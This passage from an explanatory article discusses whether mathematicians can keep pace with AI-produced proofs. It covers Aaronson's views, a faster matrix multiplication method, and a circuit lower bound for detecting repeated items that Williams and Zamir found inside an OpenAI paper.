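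According to Defector, some Fields Medal winners have begun to understand the proof. That is better evidence of progress than a shorter file, because programmers can also shorten code by packing more into each line, without making it clearer.

### Whether understanding can catch up

The worry that AI will produce proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them is reasonable, at least for the next few years. Models produced hundreds of results within weeks, and each may take specialists months to understand. The faster method for matrix multiplication is encouraging, since outsiders found several simpler proofs within about five weeks. But that problem was famous, many experts were ready to work on it, and the central trick fits on a page. A result in a field with ten specialists may take much longer to understand.

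AI can also help with the reading, as it did for Moshkovitz. Aaronson notes that people could leave understanding and applying the ideas entirely to AI models, though he would rather keep human understanding central. He expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that an intermediate step in the November paper on matrix multiplication was a major theorem in its own right, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports. The theorem is that a circuit of simple logic gates needs at least about n(log n)^a gates to check a list of n items for repeats, where a is some positive constant. Since the early 1970s, researchers had been unable to prove for comparable problems that the number of gates must grow faster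 than n. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir, who found the text long and hard to follow, could not tell whether anyone there had noticed it. A separate paper on the theorem appeared on December 4.
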